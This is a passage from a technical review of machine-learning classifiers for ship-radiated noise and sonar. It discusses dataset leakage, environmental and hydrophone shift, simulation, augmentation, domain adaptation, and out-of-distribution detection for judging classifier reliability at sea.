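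Soti and colleagues then split DeepShip by recording, and their best test result was a macro F1 of 0.72. (Macro F1 averages over the classes, counts both missed ships and wrong labels, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.) They also tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95.13%. Their version reached 99.47% on the training data but 62.13% on held-out recordings. The original publication also reports a split by recording but leaves out several details, so the cause of the gap is unknown. A published list of which recordings were used for training and which for testing is therefore stronger evidence than a statement that they were kept apart. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier studies had disclosed their splits.

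Elsborg and colleagues report 96.63% accuracy on VTUAD. The split supplied with that dataset appears to assign one-second clips at random, and on it Swin reached 89.3%, more than twice its accuracy on new ships. Elsborg and colleagues also found that adding readings such as water temperature and salinity raised one version of their network from 91.59% to 96.32%. They suggest that these readings help the network adapt to the water. But the readings change slowly, so when clips are divided at random, the network could also use them as a time stamp to identify which passage a clip came from. Testing the same network on new ships would help decide between these explanations.

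The best networks in stricter tests on DeepShip score between 60% and 70%. Cao and colleagues reached 62.45% when the test ships were absent from the training data and all the test recordings were made after the training recordings. With unfamiliar ships but no separation by date, their best network reached 68.1%, or 69.4% with extra training data. Scores near 70% are still far better than the 25% expected from guessing. A crew could also combine many clips from one passage. In a test by Soti and colleagues, combining the clips from each recording raised macro F1 from 0.62 to 0.70.

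A score above 95% on a random split of clips is therefore evidence only that a network can classify clips from a ship's passage after being trained on other clips from that passage. It may still mislabel the next ship, even in the same strait.

### When the same ship sounds different

A ship's own noise, the s(t) term of the earlier equation, changes with how the ship is operating. If a four-bladed propeller speeds up from two turns a second to three, its shaft line moves from 2 to 3 Hz and its blade line from 8 to 12 Hz, and a network that learned the old frequencies may not recognise the new ones. Cavitation also increases, which strengthens the broadband noise.

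*Underwater acoustic target recognition under working conditions mismatch* (2024) reports that accuracy falls greatly when a ship's operating condition differs from the one in training, even for the same ship in the same waters. It tests a remedy in which a network trained on many recordings from known conditions guides a second network that has only a few recordings from a new condition. Across four operating conditions, this method did better than the alternatives in every mismatched case.

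Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, trained a network to recognise individual ships by scoring how alike two recordings are. On average, two recordings of the same vessel in the ShipsEar dataset scored as slightly less alike than recordings of different vessels. Most of ShipsEar's repeat recordings show one ship arriving, waiting or leaving on a single day, and Tyagi's explanation is that what a vessel was doing affected the score more than which vessel it was. The comparison used only 13 pairs of recordings from five vessels.

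### A different hydrophone

A new hydrophone changes the g(t) term. In the earlier tug example, the classifier compared the tones at 125 and 250 Hz. If new equipment is 8 dB less sensitive at 125 Hz than at 250 Hz, the measured difference falls from +6 to −2 dB and the label changes to "cargo ship". This shift is easier to correct than a change in the ocean, because a technician can measure the equipment's response once and adjust every recording. The correction cannot recover tones that were lost in the equipment's own noise.

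The size of the effect is clearer in air, where several devices can record the same scene. *Mic-drop* (2026) trained a network to recognise everyday scenes from one device's recordings. The network scored 82.5% on that device, and its accuracy fell by 19% on average on five others. A smaller network scored 83% on the original device, and its accuracy fell by 34%. These figures show that changing the recording device alone can greatly reduce accuracy, but they do not predict the loss for hydrophones.

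Underwater recordings from different sites are usually also made with different equipment. Tyagi scored ShipsEar recordings against two comparison sets using AUC, here the probability that two recordings of one ship score as more alike than recordings of two different ships. AUC was 0.857 when the comparison set also included recordings from Brazil, but fell to 0.560 when it contained only ShipsEar recordings, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Much of the apparent skill had come from telling ShipsEar's Spanish recordings from the Brazilian ones.

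Tyagi's network was then tested on recordings from ONC, none of which it had trained on. For ships absent from training, AUC was 0.824 on the Brazilian recordings, whose equipment was familiar, and 0.527 on ONC's. The AUC of an automated method that matches machinery tones also fell, from 0.761 to 0.599, so the problem is not confined to neural networks. The ONC result is uncertain because it covers 17 passages by seven ships. The drop also can't be attributed to the hydrophone alone, since the ships and the water were new as well. The DeepShip-to-ShipsEar test by Hu and colleagues has the same limitation.

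Cao and colleagues added ONC recordings to the DeepShip training data. Their best network gained 1.3 points from recordings made at DeepShip's own stations and 0.7 points from those made elsewhere. Both gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they do not establish whether matching the hydrophone matters.

### What a clean test of the ocean's effect would need

To isolate environment shift, a test has to use the same ships in different water. A developer could train a network on the winter passages of one group of ships, then test it on a second group in both winter and summer. Suppose it labels 65% of the second group's winter clips correctly and 50% of their summer clips. If the ships, their speeds, their loads and the equipment are the same in both seasons, the 15-point difference is due to the ocean. If the summer test used different ships, accuracy might drop because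 those ships are harder to classify.

Ferries are good candidates because they repeat the same route all year. A stricter version would record one passage on two matched hydrophones at once, such as one above and one below a thermocline. The ship's noise would then be nearly identical in both recordings, apart from differences caused by each hydrophone's direction from the ship. Tyagi asks for similar data, with the same ships recorded on independent days at two or more installations and each ship's speed logged.

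Existing tests meet only some of these conditions. In the DeepShip study that compared three splits, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on the Matthews scale as the time between the training and test parts of a recording increased. The ship was the same throughout, so its changing distance from the hydrophone is a likely cause, but the test covers minutes, not seasons. Splitting DeepShip by date does not hold out a season either. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) trains on recordings up to November 2017, which already span all four seasons, and tests on later ones. Almost 60% of its test samples also come from ships that are new to the network.

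Newer archives make a better test possible. UniqueShip covers seven years, records each ship's speed and draught, and includes 108 hours of sound from 109 passenger ships. Hashemi and colleagues have not yet fully extracted its temperature and salinity readings, which a developer would need to show how much the water had changed. ONCship has recordings from six stations over ten years, so a developer could hold out a whole station for testing. For waters outside Canada, *The DeuteroNoise dataset* (2026) offers calibrated recordings from several European sea basins, which would make it easier to separate the effect of a new site from that of a new hydrophone.

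## Can training prepare a classifier for oceans it has not heard?

Developers cannot record every ship in every kind of water, so they try to vary the training data or make the network less sensitive to conditions. Most of these methods are forms of domain generalisation, which uses only data that the developer already has, so a navy can use it before it knows where a vessel will sail. (A domain is a set of recordings made under similar conditions, such as one site in one season.) Unsupervised domain adaptation also needs recordings from the new site, though these need not be labelled.

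### Simulating many channels

A propagation model computes how sound travels through a specified piece of ocean. The developer chooses a sound speed profile, a water depth, a seabed, and positions for the source and the hydrophone. A program such as BELLHOP, which traces beams of sound, then computes the delay and strength of each arrival at the hydrophone. To make a training clip, the developer applies these delays and strengths to the source sound and adds noise. Repeating this for many profiles and seabeds makes the network more likely to rely on cues that persist in all of them.

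Ships make this harder because a real recording already contains one channel and some noise. Passing it through a simulated channel gives

h₂ ∗ (h₁ ∗ s + n₁) + n₂

where h₁ and n₁ come from the original recording, and h₂ and n₂ from the simulation. The clip then has two sets of interference notches, one from each channel. Simulating the ship's noise as well avoids this, and Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *A data augmentation method for underwater acoustic target recognition*, combine physical models with learned ones to do so. But the simulated ship may then lack details that real ships have.

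Using random channels instead of an ocean model takes less computation. Tyagi made three copies of each training segment and altered each copy with a random combination of changes. One change adds a few weaker reflections, which alters the strength of a ship's tones but not their frequencies. Another varies the hydrophone's frequency response, so that the network cannot rely on the equipment to recognise a ship. The network still did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar Canadian recordings, though that test was small.

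Measured channels can make simulated ones more realistic. *Diffusion-based Surrogate Model for Time-varying Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2025) describes a channel-generating network that developers can fine-tune on measurements from the area of interest. Fine-tuning requires a trip to measure channels in the area, but no recordings of targets there.

### From simulation to the South China Sea

*Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* introduced the benchmark UAMR-ShiftBench in June 2026 to test networks trained on simulated channels. It measures the effects of four shifts separately: lower SNR, unseen environments, unseen signal settings such as the carrier frequency, and the move from simulation to the sea. The networks classify artificial waveforms rather than ships. There are seven kinds, mostly communication signals, so guessing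 would score 14.3%.

The team trained the networks on BELLHOP simulations of eight environments at two sites on the continental shelf. The four unseen environments were at a third site, on the continental slope. For the last shift, the team recorded 700 signals at sea in March 2025 and 1,400 in November. The table gives the accuracy of the four best networks. Both simulated columns cover SNRs between 0 and 20 dB.

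| Network | Familiar simulated water | Unseen simulated water | Sea, March | Sea, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-TriCA (the team's own) | 95.3% | 93.7% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| IQFormer | 94.0% | 91.1% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| S&SEFM | 85.7% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 65.5% |
| TSTR | 79.2% | 78.5% | 60.7% | 71.9% |

These networks scored less than 3 points lower in simulated water they had not trained on. Noise lowered scores far more. SCP-TriCA's score fell to 65.5% in familiar water when the SNR dropped below 0 dB, which was outside its training range. Unseen signal settings lowered its score by about 2 points at the original SNR. At sea, the other three networks scored 7 to 30 points lower than in familiar simulated water.

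The unseen simulated water was probably easy because it shared the simulator's simplifications. Every environment had a flat bottom made of the same sediment, and the team did not simulate the frequency shifts that moving vessels cause. Unseen simulated water can be harder than this. In the TNO study of steel and granite spheres, local data could improve results much more when the sound speed profile was new.

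Results on simulated data also predicted poorly which design would work at sea. IQFormer came second in every simulated test but last of the four in November. SCP-TriCA has a component that controls how much one of its inputs counts for each signal. Removing this component lowered the average score over the simulated shifts by 1 point and the November score by 17.

The team also passed signals through two measured Norwegian channels that it had not used to train or choose the networks. IQFormer scored 91.9% on a stable fjord channel and 70.3% on a continental shelf channel that changed more over time. SCP-TriCA scored 94.1% and 90.3%. This is good evidence that SCP-TriCA's advantage extends beyond the South China Sea. It also suggests that changes in the channel over time cause part of the gap between simulation and sea. The gap may be larger for ship classifiers, because a computer can generate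 a communication signal exactly but can only approximate a ship's noise.

### Which parts of a simulated sonar image must be accurate?

Simulated images can help when real ones are scarce. In *S3Simulator* (2024), adding simulated side-scan sonar images of ships and planes to the training data raised a support vector machine's accuracy on real images from 77% to 88%. Neural networks gained 3 to 6 percentage points.

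Blanford and Williams studied how realistic such images need to be. They scanned plastic spheres and a bed of plastic pellets in air, where they could control the conditions closely, and simulated the same scenes. They then trained 14 small networks to tell real images from simulated ones. From each network's AUC, p, they calculated an apparent fidelity:

α = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

α is 0 when the network separates the two sources perfectly (p = 1) and 1 when it does no better than chance (p = 0.5).

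The networks easily recognised simulated spheres on a bare surface. When Blanford and Williams put the same real and simulated spheres on a measured pellet background, α rose for most networks, meaning the simulated spheres were harder to recognise. Simulated backgrounds were also easy to recognise on their own, with α mostly below 0.1 (an AUC above about 0.99), but harder to recognise when they contained a measured sphere. Blanford and Williams suggest that simulations of complex scenes may not need to be as accurate, because the same flaws are harder for the networks to detect there.

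They did not train a target classifier on the simulated images, so the experiment does not show how much a given flaw would reduce accuracy. A network might learn to find mines from obviously simulated images if the flaws are unrelated to the features that identify a mine. Shadows are a particular concern because they help reveal a mine's shape, and the combined images in this experiment had no shadows on the pellets. *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation* (2026) found that simulated images closely matched the local texture of real ones, but that ships with complex shadows matched less well.

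### Does simulation cover only what its authors thought of?

The main objection to simulation is that a developer can vary only the conditions that the simulator includes. A network trained on a thousand flat seabeds has had no training on a sloping one, and a test set from the same simulator will not reveal the problem. The South China Sea results support this objection. Blanford and Williams point out that generating images or sounds with a network trained on existing data adds no information that the data lacked, so it does not solve the problem either.

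The usual objection to training on recordings from every ocean is that nobody can record rare targets in all of them. Suppose a navy wanted one hour of a particular submarine in each combination of 12 monthly sound-speed profiles, 4 seabeds, 5 water depths and 10 distances. That would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days of continuous recording, even at a single speed and in calm weather, and many navies could not borrow the submarine for a day.

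This is a good reason to train on simulated data, but it does not make a score on simulated data trustworthy. Testing needs far fewer real recordings than training does. The sea recordings in UAMR-ShiftBench make up about 1% of its signals, yet they revealed losses that the simulated tests had missed. A developer with a few hundred real recordings may learn more by keeping some for testing than by adding them all to a large simulated training set. The same objection applies to the simulations navies use in acceptance tests.

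### Adding noise and filtering

Data augmentation makes altered copies of training clips and keeps their labels. Copies with added noise prepare a network for low SNR, much as training on rough-sea recordings does. Filtered copies imitate the effect of distance or a different hydrophone.

Methods designed for photographs can do harm when applied to sonar. A dog is still recognisable after the colours of its photograph are changed, but *Deep learning for echo sounder data* (2026) warns that the balance between frequencies can distinguish one class of echo from another. In the tug example, an arbitrary change to that balance could make a recording labelled "tug" sound like a cargo ship.

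Even adding noise gives mixed results. Xu, Xie and Wang (2023) tested it with four types of spectrogram in *Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition based on Smoothness-inducing Regularization and Spectrogram-based Data Augmentation*. Adding noise raised accuracy on ShipsEar by 1 to 3 points with all four, but on DeepShip the effect ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.0.

They propose a safer way to use noisy copies. The network learns its labels only from the original clips, and a second term penalises it when noise changes its output:

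loss = classification loss on the original + α [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

Here p is the set of class scores for the original, q is the set for the noisy copy, and α is a weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of scores are. If noise changes the scores for "tug" and "cargo ship" from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the term in brackets is 0.54. It is zero if the scores stay the same. In this kind of training, an unrealistic noisy copy can make the network underconfident but cannot directly teach it a wrong label.

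With α at 0.5, this method matched or beat ordinary noise augmentation on DeepShip for all four types of spectrogram, by up to 1.8 points. The gain was larger when Xu and colleagues added heavy noise to the test clips, at SNRs of −15 to 10 dB. A network trained with the penalty then scored 73.0%, against 68.7% with ordinary augmentation. The test noise was the same artificial kind as the training noise, only louder, so this result doesn't show whether the method would help in a real storm.

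Augmentation also cannot make up for a lack of different ships. Hjelmervik, Ortiz-Toro and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation and Preprocessing Techniques for Enhanced Underwater Detection and Classification*, mixed ShipsEar recordings of small boats with background noise and other ships, adjusting each vessel's sound for distance. They divided the original recordings into three groups and made each training set of 1,000 mixtures from one group. In the hardest case, with another ship nearby, a network trained on the second group's mixtures detected the first group's boats with an AUC of 0.91. The same network trained on the third group's mixtures scored 0.52, little better than guessing.

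### Features tied to physics

A developer can also choose inputs that the ocean is less likely to change, such as the propeller's rhythm. Hjelmervik and colleagues found that a nearby ship degraded a detector based on DEMON less than one based on total loudness. The DEMON detector's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, while the loudness detector's fell from 1 to 0.67. But such an input helps only if the target produces it strongly enough. DEMON was almost useless on one of the three groups of recordings, in which the boats had a weaker propeller rhythm.

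SCP-TriCA combines a spectrogram with two inputs based on how communication signals work. One maps the regular repetition that modulation creates. The other contains the spectra of the signal's second and fourth powers. Some signals carry data by flipping the sign of a wave, and squaring the wave removes the flips and leaves a steady tone.

Of the three inputs used alone, the repetition map did best under the simulated shifts, averaging 67.7%, but worst at sea, with about 65%. The network scored over 90% in both sea trials when it used all three inputs. Combining several physical cues therefore seems safer than choosing the one that does best in simulation.

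### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained audio model has learned from thousands of hours of sound, usually speech, music or everyday noises. Developers can keep the model fixed and train a simple classifier on its outputs, or fine-tune the whole model on ship recordings. They hope that a model exposed to many microphones and backgrounds will depend less on any one of them.

*Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 pretrained models, all kept fixed. The best on DeepShip was BEATs, which had learned from YouTube clips. A simple classifier trained on its outputs scored 65.4%, against 56.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on an averaged spectrogram. All the test recordings were made later than the training recordings, and some were of ships absent from the training set.

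BEATs' outputs still depended on recording conditions. They were much better at matching clips from the same recording (AUC 0.90) than clips from the same type of ship (0.61). The simple classifier had to rely on the few outputs that carried information about ship type, and it may need different ones in another ocean.

Experience with underwater sound was not enough by itself. The model trained on whale calls scored only 45.9%, and the one trained on coral reefs 57.8%. Cao and colleagues compared pretraining on 5,000 hours of general audio, on 3,905 hours of Canadian underwater recordings, and on both:

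| Pretraining data | DeepShip (Canada) | ShipsEar (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| General audio | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Canadian underwater recordings | 61.4% | 62.4% |
| Both | 62.5% | 76.2% |

Training on general audio prepared classifiers for the Spanish recordings better than training on sound from a different sea, and training on both worked best. The combined set was also the largest, which may explain part of its advantage.

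In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most striking claim for performance in a new ocean. They built their system, UATR-SLM, by fine-tuning a model trained on 300,000 hours of speech on DeepShip, then tested it on passenger ships from ShipsEar without further training. It correctly labelled 80.3% of five-second clips and 96.7% of whole recordings. Three ordinary networks trained only on DeepShip correctly labelled 59% to 68% of the clips.

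That result is weaker than it looks. The 96.7% is 29 of 30 recordings, and more than one is of the same ferry. Huang and colleagues also tested only passenger ships, so a network that labelled everything "passenger ship" would have scored 100%. The result would be much stronger evidence if they had also reported how often the system mistook other Spanish vessels for passenger ships.

Sonar images provide better evidence for pretraining, which helped the large networks of Moore and colleagues to recognise targets in an unseen region.

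### Training a network to ignore the site

Adversarial training tries to remove information about recording conditions from the network's internal features. An encoder f turns each clip into features, and a classifier c uses them to identify the ship. A third part, the discriminator d, uses the same features to guess which site the clip came from. The training goals are:

- d minimises L_site, its error in guessing the site.
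- c minimises L_class, the error in identifying ships, using labelled clips only.
- f minimises L_class − λL_site, where λ sets the balance.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns features that help identify ships but make the site hard to guess. In practice, software reverses the sign of the discriminator's correction before passing it back to the encoder. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) describes a variant for speech in which the classifier also acts as the discriminator.

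Some versions need no data from the new site. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* uses the distance, water depth and wind speed logged in ShipsEar instead of the site. It reached 80.95% on 12 classes. But the windiest category covers only 11 to 18 km/h, a gentle breeze, and the deepest water is 20 metres. The network cannot learn to ignore a gale or a deep thermocline from this data.

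Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled clips from the archive and unlabelled clips from the new site. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Underwater signal recognition based on integrating domain adaptation framework*, applied it across different marine conditions and reported better recognition. Miao and colleagues used it to align simulated sound fields with sea-trial data.

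Alignment can fail even when the discriminator performs no better than chance. In the tug example, a reading of −6 dB indicates a cargo ship in the archive but a tug at the new site. The encoder produces the same output for identical inputs, so it cannot correct this unless something else in the clip reveals the second path.

Aligning the archive's features with those of the new recordings can also cause errors when the mix of ships changes. Suppose the archive's clips are half tugs and half cargo ships, while those from the new site are 10% tugs and 90% cargo ships. If the two sets of features match perfectly, a classifier that labels the archive correctly will label half of the new clips "tug". At least 40% of the new clips are then mislabeled cargo ships, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The problem is worse for a crew searching for a submarine, because if half the archive's clips are of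 submarines and none of the new ones are, perfect alignment would still make the classifier label half of the new clips "submarine".

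## How can a crew tell at sea that the classifier has become unreliable?

A crew at sea rarely knows what a contact is, so it cannot measure the classifier's error rate directly. It has to rely on signs such as unfamiliar water, unusual recordings, changes in the classifier's output, and mistakes on the few ships whose identity it knows.

### Comparing the water with the training data

An expendable bathythermograph is a probe that falls through the water and sends back the temperature at each depth along a thin wire. Medwin's formula turns these temperatures into a sound speed profile, which the crew can compare with the profiles behind the training recordings. The comparison should ignore the average speed, because the better New England networks tolerated a uniform shift of 10 m/s but did badly when the profile changed shape. One simple measure is

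Δ = √( average over depth of [(c − c̄) − (c′ − c̄′)]² )

where c is today's sound speed at each depth, c′ the speed in a training profile, and c̄ and c̄′ their averages over depth. A uniform shift gives Δ = 0. If the speed rises steadily by 3 m/s from surface to seabed in the archive but falls steadily by 20 m/s today, Δ is 6.6 m/s.

A bathythermograph does not measure salinity, so it cannot detect the change in sound speed where saltier water has flowed in along the seabed. An extra 3 grams of salt per kilogram of seawater raises the sound speed by about 3.6 m/s, as much as one degree of warming.

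Casts also go out of date. Acoustics Today (2022) shows that propagation at one place can change considerably within 24 hours, and describes a passing eddy that altered the whole pattern of transmission loss over several days. Ocean forecasts fill the gaps between casts, but they can predict an eddy in the wrong place. If a new cast differs from the forecast, the crew should make more casts.

The sonar's hydrophones measure noise continuously. In a 12 m/s wind, the earlier formula predicts about 70 dB at 1 kHz. If noise in the training recordings never exceeded 65 dB, the classifier is working in louder noise than it was trained on. If the hydrophones record 80 dB, wind is not the main cause, and the crew should look for rain, nearby ships or a fault in the sonar.

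This works only if the people who built the archive recorded the conditions. Even then, it measures how much the water differs from those conditions, not how much that difference affects the classifier.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a recording is

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unlike the training data an input is, without knowing its true label. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Before the network outputs class scores that add up to one, it computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function converts them:

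p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The classifier's confidence is the largest softmax probability, p_k. The temperature, T, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input, but high confidence does not guarantee a familiar one, because softmax uses only the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 99.7%, and so do raw scores of 2, −4 and −5.

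The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T at 1, the first clip has an energy of −8.0 and the second −2.0. The higher energy marks the second clip as less familiar.

Distance scores use the network's internal features instead. Let v be the feature vector of the new clip, m_k the average vector of class k in training, and C the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within a class. The Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form, is

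d = min over k of (v − m_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m_k)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a clip lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of each feature. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A clip that differs from the average by 4 units on only the first feature has a squared distance of 16, while one that differs by 4 units on only the second has a squared distance of 1.

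A nearest-neighbour score compares the clip with individual training clips. Hu and colleagues calculate its cosine similarity to 8,000 of them, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, and use

d = −(20th-largest cosine similarity)

Using the 20th-closest match instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to one odd training clip. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the score does not rely on each class forming a single compact cluster.

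### How well do the scores find unknown ships?

*Novelty Detection in Underwater Acoustic Environments for Maritime Surveillance* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a detector can recognise a ship class as unknown, withholding one DeepShip class at a time from training. The method combines ODIN, which raises the softmax temperature and shifts each input slightly in the direction that increases the network's confidence, with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off. It then measures how far the resulting spread of class scores lies from the spread typical of each known class.

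In the table, AUC measures how well the novelty scores separate unknown clips from known ones. The last column gives the share of known clips that the full method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unknown clips.

| Unknown type | AUC, softmax confidence | AUC, full method | Known clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 0.760 | 0.787 | 70% |
| Passenger ship | 0.678 | 0.749 | 82% |
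| Tanker | 0.701 | 0.718 | 82% |
| Tug | 0.723 | 0.751 | 74% |
| DeepShip average | 0.707 | 0.750 | 77% |
| ShipsEar average | 0.558 | 0.604 | 80% |

The full method is better than softmax confidence, but at that threshold it would raise too many false alarms for a crew to use. A sonar with eight channels and one decision per channel every 5 seconds makes 5,760 decisions an hour. If all the ships in range were of known types, a 77% rate would wrongly flag about 4,400 of them. For one of the four ShipsEar classes, the AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. Kim and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset separately, so these results do not cover a move to new waters.

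Running time also limits the method. Processing a recording with 100 passes through the network took more than twice as long as the recording itself, but going beyond about 20 passes brought little further benefit.

Detecting unfamiliar sounds gets harder when the recording conditions also change. Hu and colleagues tested a network with a Mahalanobis score on DeepShip recordings altered to simulate different sea conditions and hydrophones, and the AUC for unseen ship types was 0.556. The AUC was 0.541 when a network trained on DeepShip was tested on ShipsEar. The method of Kim and colleagues scored no higher than 0.52 in these tests. Pure background noise was easier to recognise, with a Mahalanobis AUC of 0.853 under the simulated conditions and 0.630 on ShipsEar.

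Rejection thresholds set in familiar water also became unreliable. Hu and colleagues set a threshold to reject 5% of clips from known ship types, but under the simulated conditions it rejected 14.3% of them and only 17.6% of clips from unknown types. At those rates, a crew can infer almost nothing from a rejection about whether the ship is of a new type.

An unfamiliar ship of a familiar type can also look unknown. Hu and colleagues' system, which uses such scores to adapt at sea, rejected 30.0% of clips from known vessels but 45.1% of clips from new vessels of known types. For the new vessels, the AUC against unseen types was only 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. The detector had partly learned to recognise whether a particular ship had been in the training data.

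Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Open-world source-free adaptation for underwater acoustic target recognition*. Source-free adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled recordings from a new site without using the original training data. Hu and colleagues report that adaptation still worked when those recordings included unknown classes, but that rejecting the unknowns with the finished network's scores was close to random.

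Results on sonar images are somewhat more encouraging. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* describes Null Space Analysis, which measures how much of the input to a network layer has no effect on the layer's output. The method detected unknown objects in sonar data better than two other methods.

### Learning what is normal in the area

An active sonar can collect its reference data where it is operating, because nearly all its contacts are clutter. Stinco, Tesei and LePage did this in *Unsupervised active sonar contact classification through anomaly detection*, using an array designed to be towed by an underwater robot. Their software describes each contact with 32 numbers, including measures of how its energy spreads over time and frequency. It groups the local contacts into clusters, then drops very small clusters and the outermost 20% of points in the others,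 in case a real target was present during the survey.

The similarity of a new contact to the local clutter is

ρ = α₁Θ₁ + α₂Θ₂ + … + α_KΘ_K

where α_k is the share of clutter contacts in cluster k, and Θ_k falls from 1 towards 0 as the contact moves away from that cluster's centre. A contact with a very low ρ counts as a target.

The team tested this on 2,098 contacts from a run of about two hours. The target was an echo-repeater, a towed device that receives the sonar's pulse and sends back an artificial echo. After learning from 800 clutter contacts, which take only 40 minutes to collect, the software labelled close to 80% of target contacts correctly and mistook close to 10% of clutter for targets. At almost 20 contacts a minute, that is about two false alarms a minute. A convolutional network did better, but it had been trained on weeks of labelled data from two sea trials.

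The team picked the 800 contacts at random from the same run, excluding those near the target's known position. A crew would have to use contacts from an earlier survey, so its results could be worse if the clutter had changed since. A rise in the share of contacts flagged as anomalies could warn the crew of such a change. If the share was 10% in the survey and later climbs to 30% in every direction, the ship has probably moved into different clutter, and a classifier trained elsewhere also deserves less trust.

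### Watching the classifier's output

Suppose the eight-channel sonar has a false-alarm rate of 1% and no targets are present. It produces about 58 alarms an hour, or about one a minute. If the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, it produces about 173 an hour, or one every 21 seconds. The crew can notice this change without knowing what caused any single alarm.

A jump in the hourly count to 173 could come from one unusual ship. A ship that stays in range for five minutes produces 60 decisions on each channel, so one heard on two channels could account for all 115 extra alarms. Chance could be ruled out if all decisions were independent, because the hourly count at the 1% rate would then vary by only about 8 either way. The crew should count encounters as well as decisions, and check whether the alarms come from many directions or just one.

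A fall in alarms is harder to interpret, because a classifier that has stopped finding targets would look the same on a display as a sea with no targets. This happened in the earlier AUC example, where a change in the water halved every score.

A crew can detect some errors that leave the number of alarms unchanged by tracking how often the classifier reports each type of ship. If tugs normally make up 20% of encounters but make up 50% on a particular day, either the traffic has changed or the classifier is mislabelling other ships as tugs. Shipping records for the area can help the crew determine which explanation is correct.

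Confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) found that image classifiers became much less well calibrated on noisy or blurred pictures and on aerial photographs from a different collection. *VI-PANN* (2024) checks calibration by discarding the most uncertain predictions and seeing whether performance on the rest improves, as it should for a well-calibrated model. Its tests include ship recordings from the ShipsEar dataset, which differ greatly from the model's training audio. The check needs labels, so a navy would have to run it before sailing or on ships it can identify.

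Some methods estimate accuracy at sea without labels for the new clips. In one, the developer measures accuracy on labelled recordings of ships absent from training. If accuracy is 70%, the developer finds the confidence level that 70% of those clips exceed, say 0.62. If only 50% of clips at sea exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 50%. This works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. If the network stays confident when it is wrong, the estimate will be too high.

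*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) estimates the size of a shift by comparing a model's outputs on new images with its outputs on familiar images that have been deliberately corrupted in a known way, then corrects the model's confidence accordingly. A sonar developer could do the same by adding noise or a second sound path to labelled recordings. However, the experiments used images, and the correction could mislead if the real change at sea did not resemble any of the simulated ones.

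No such method can detect the mislabelled tug in the earlier example from its reading alone, because −6 dB was typical of cargo ships in training. But cargo ships in the same water give −18 dB, which no ship gave in training, so a crew that looks at all the traffic might notice the change.

### Checking against known sounds

Ships that use AIS provide a few true labels. When one passes with no other ship nearby, the crew can compare its registered type with the classifier's output. Decrop and colleagues showed that such labels can be collected on a large scale by pairing 116 days of recordings from two North Sea stations with AIS data.

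The result is uncertain when only a few ships have been checked. Suppose a classifier labelled two thirds of new ships correctly before the voyage, and 20 AIS ships have passed since. The crew should expect about 13 correct labels. Eleven would be unremarkable, but eight or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time if the classifier's accuracy had not changed. Each ship should count once, however many clips it produced.

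Researchers use ship noise to estimate ocean temperature and salinity, according to Acoustics Today. A crew could also compare a known passing ship's interference pattern with the one the propagation model predicts, and make a new cast if the two differ.

AIS ships are nearly all merchant vessels at the surface. Their sound starts above the thermocline, so good results on them do not show that the classifier can recognise a source below it. The crew can test this with a towed source, because they choose its depth and know what it transmits. If the source plays the same recording each day and the label changes, the cause must be the water, the noise or the equipment. The crew can also use the source to measure transmission loss directly. But it needs a vessel to tow it, and a loudspeaker cannot reproduce every feature of a real ship's sound. Low notes were a problem in the whale trials in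 the Gulf of Mexico.

### New water or a new target?

An out-of-distribution score depends on the received sound, which is shaped by both the source and the channel. In familiar water, a new type of vessel whose 250 Hz tone is 18 dB stronger than its 125 Hz tone would produce a reading of −18 dB, the same as the cargo ship produces through the second path. A detector that uses only this reading must give both ships the same score.

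Kim and colleagues make the same point about real recordings, writing that the environment can distort known signals until they resemble unknown ones. *DM-POSA*, a machine-learning paper on adapting networks to new conditions, describes changed conditions and new classes as each making the other harder to recognise.

Checking the other contacts helps a crew tell new water from a new target, because only new water affects most of them. Hu and colleagues compare the 25th percentile of the latest 600 scores with its value in familiar conditions. Suppose familiar scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the 25th percentile is 0.25. If a new target then supplies 60 of the 600 scores, all equal to 2, the percentile rises only to 0.28. If new water instead adds 0.5 to every score, the percentile rises to 0.75.

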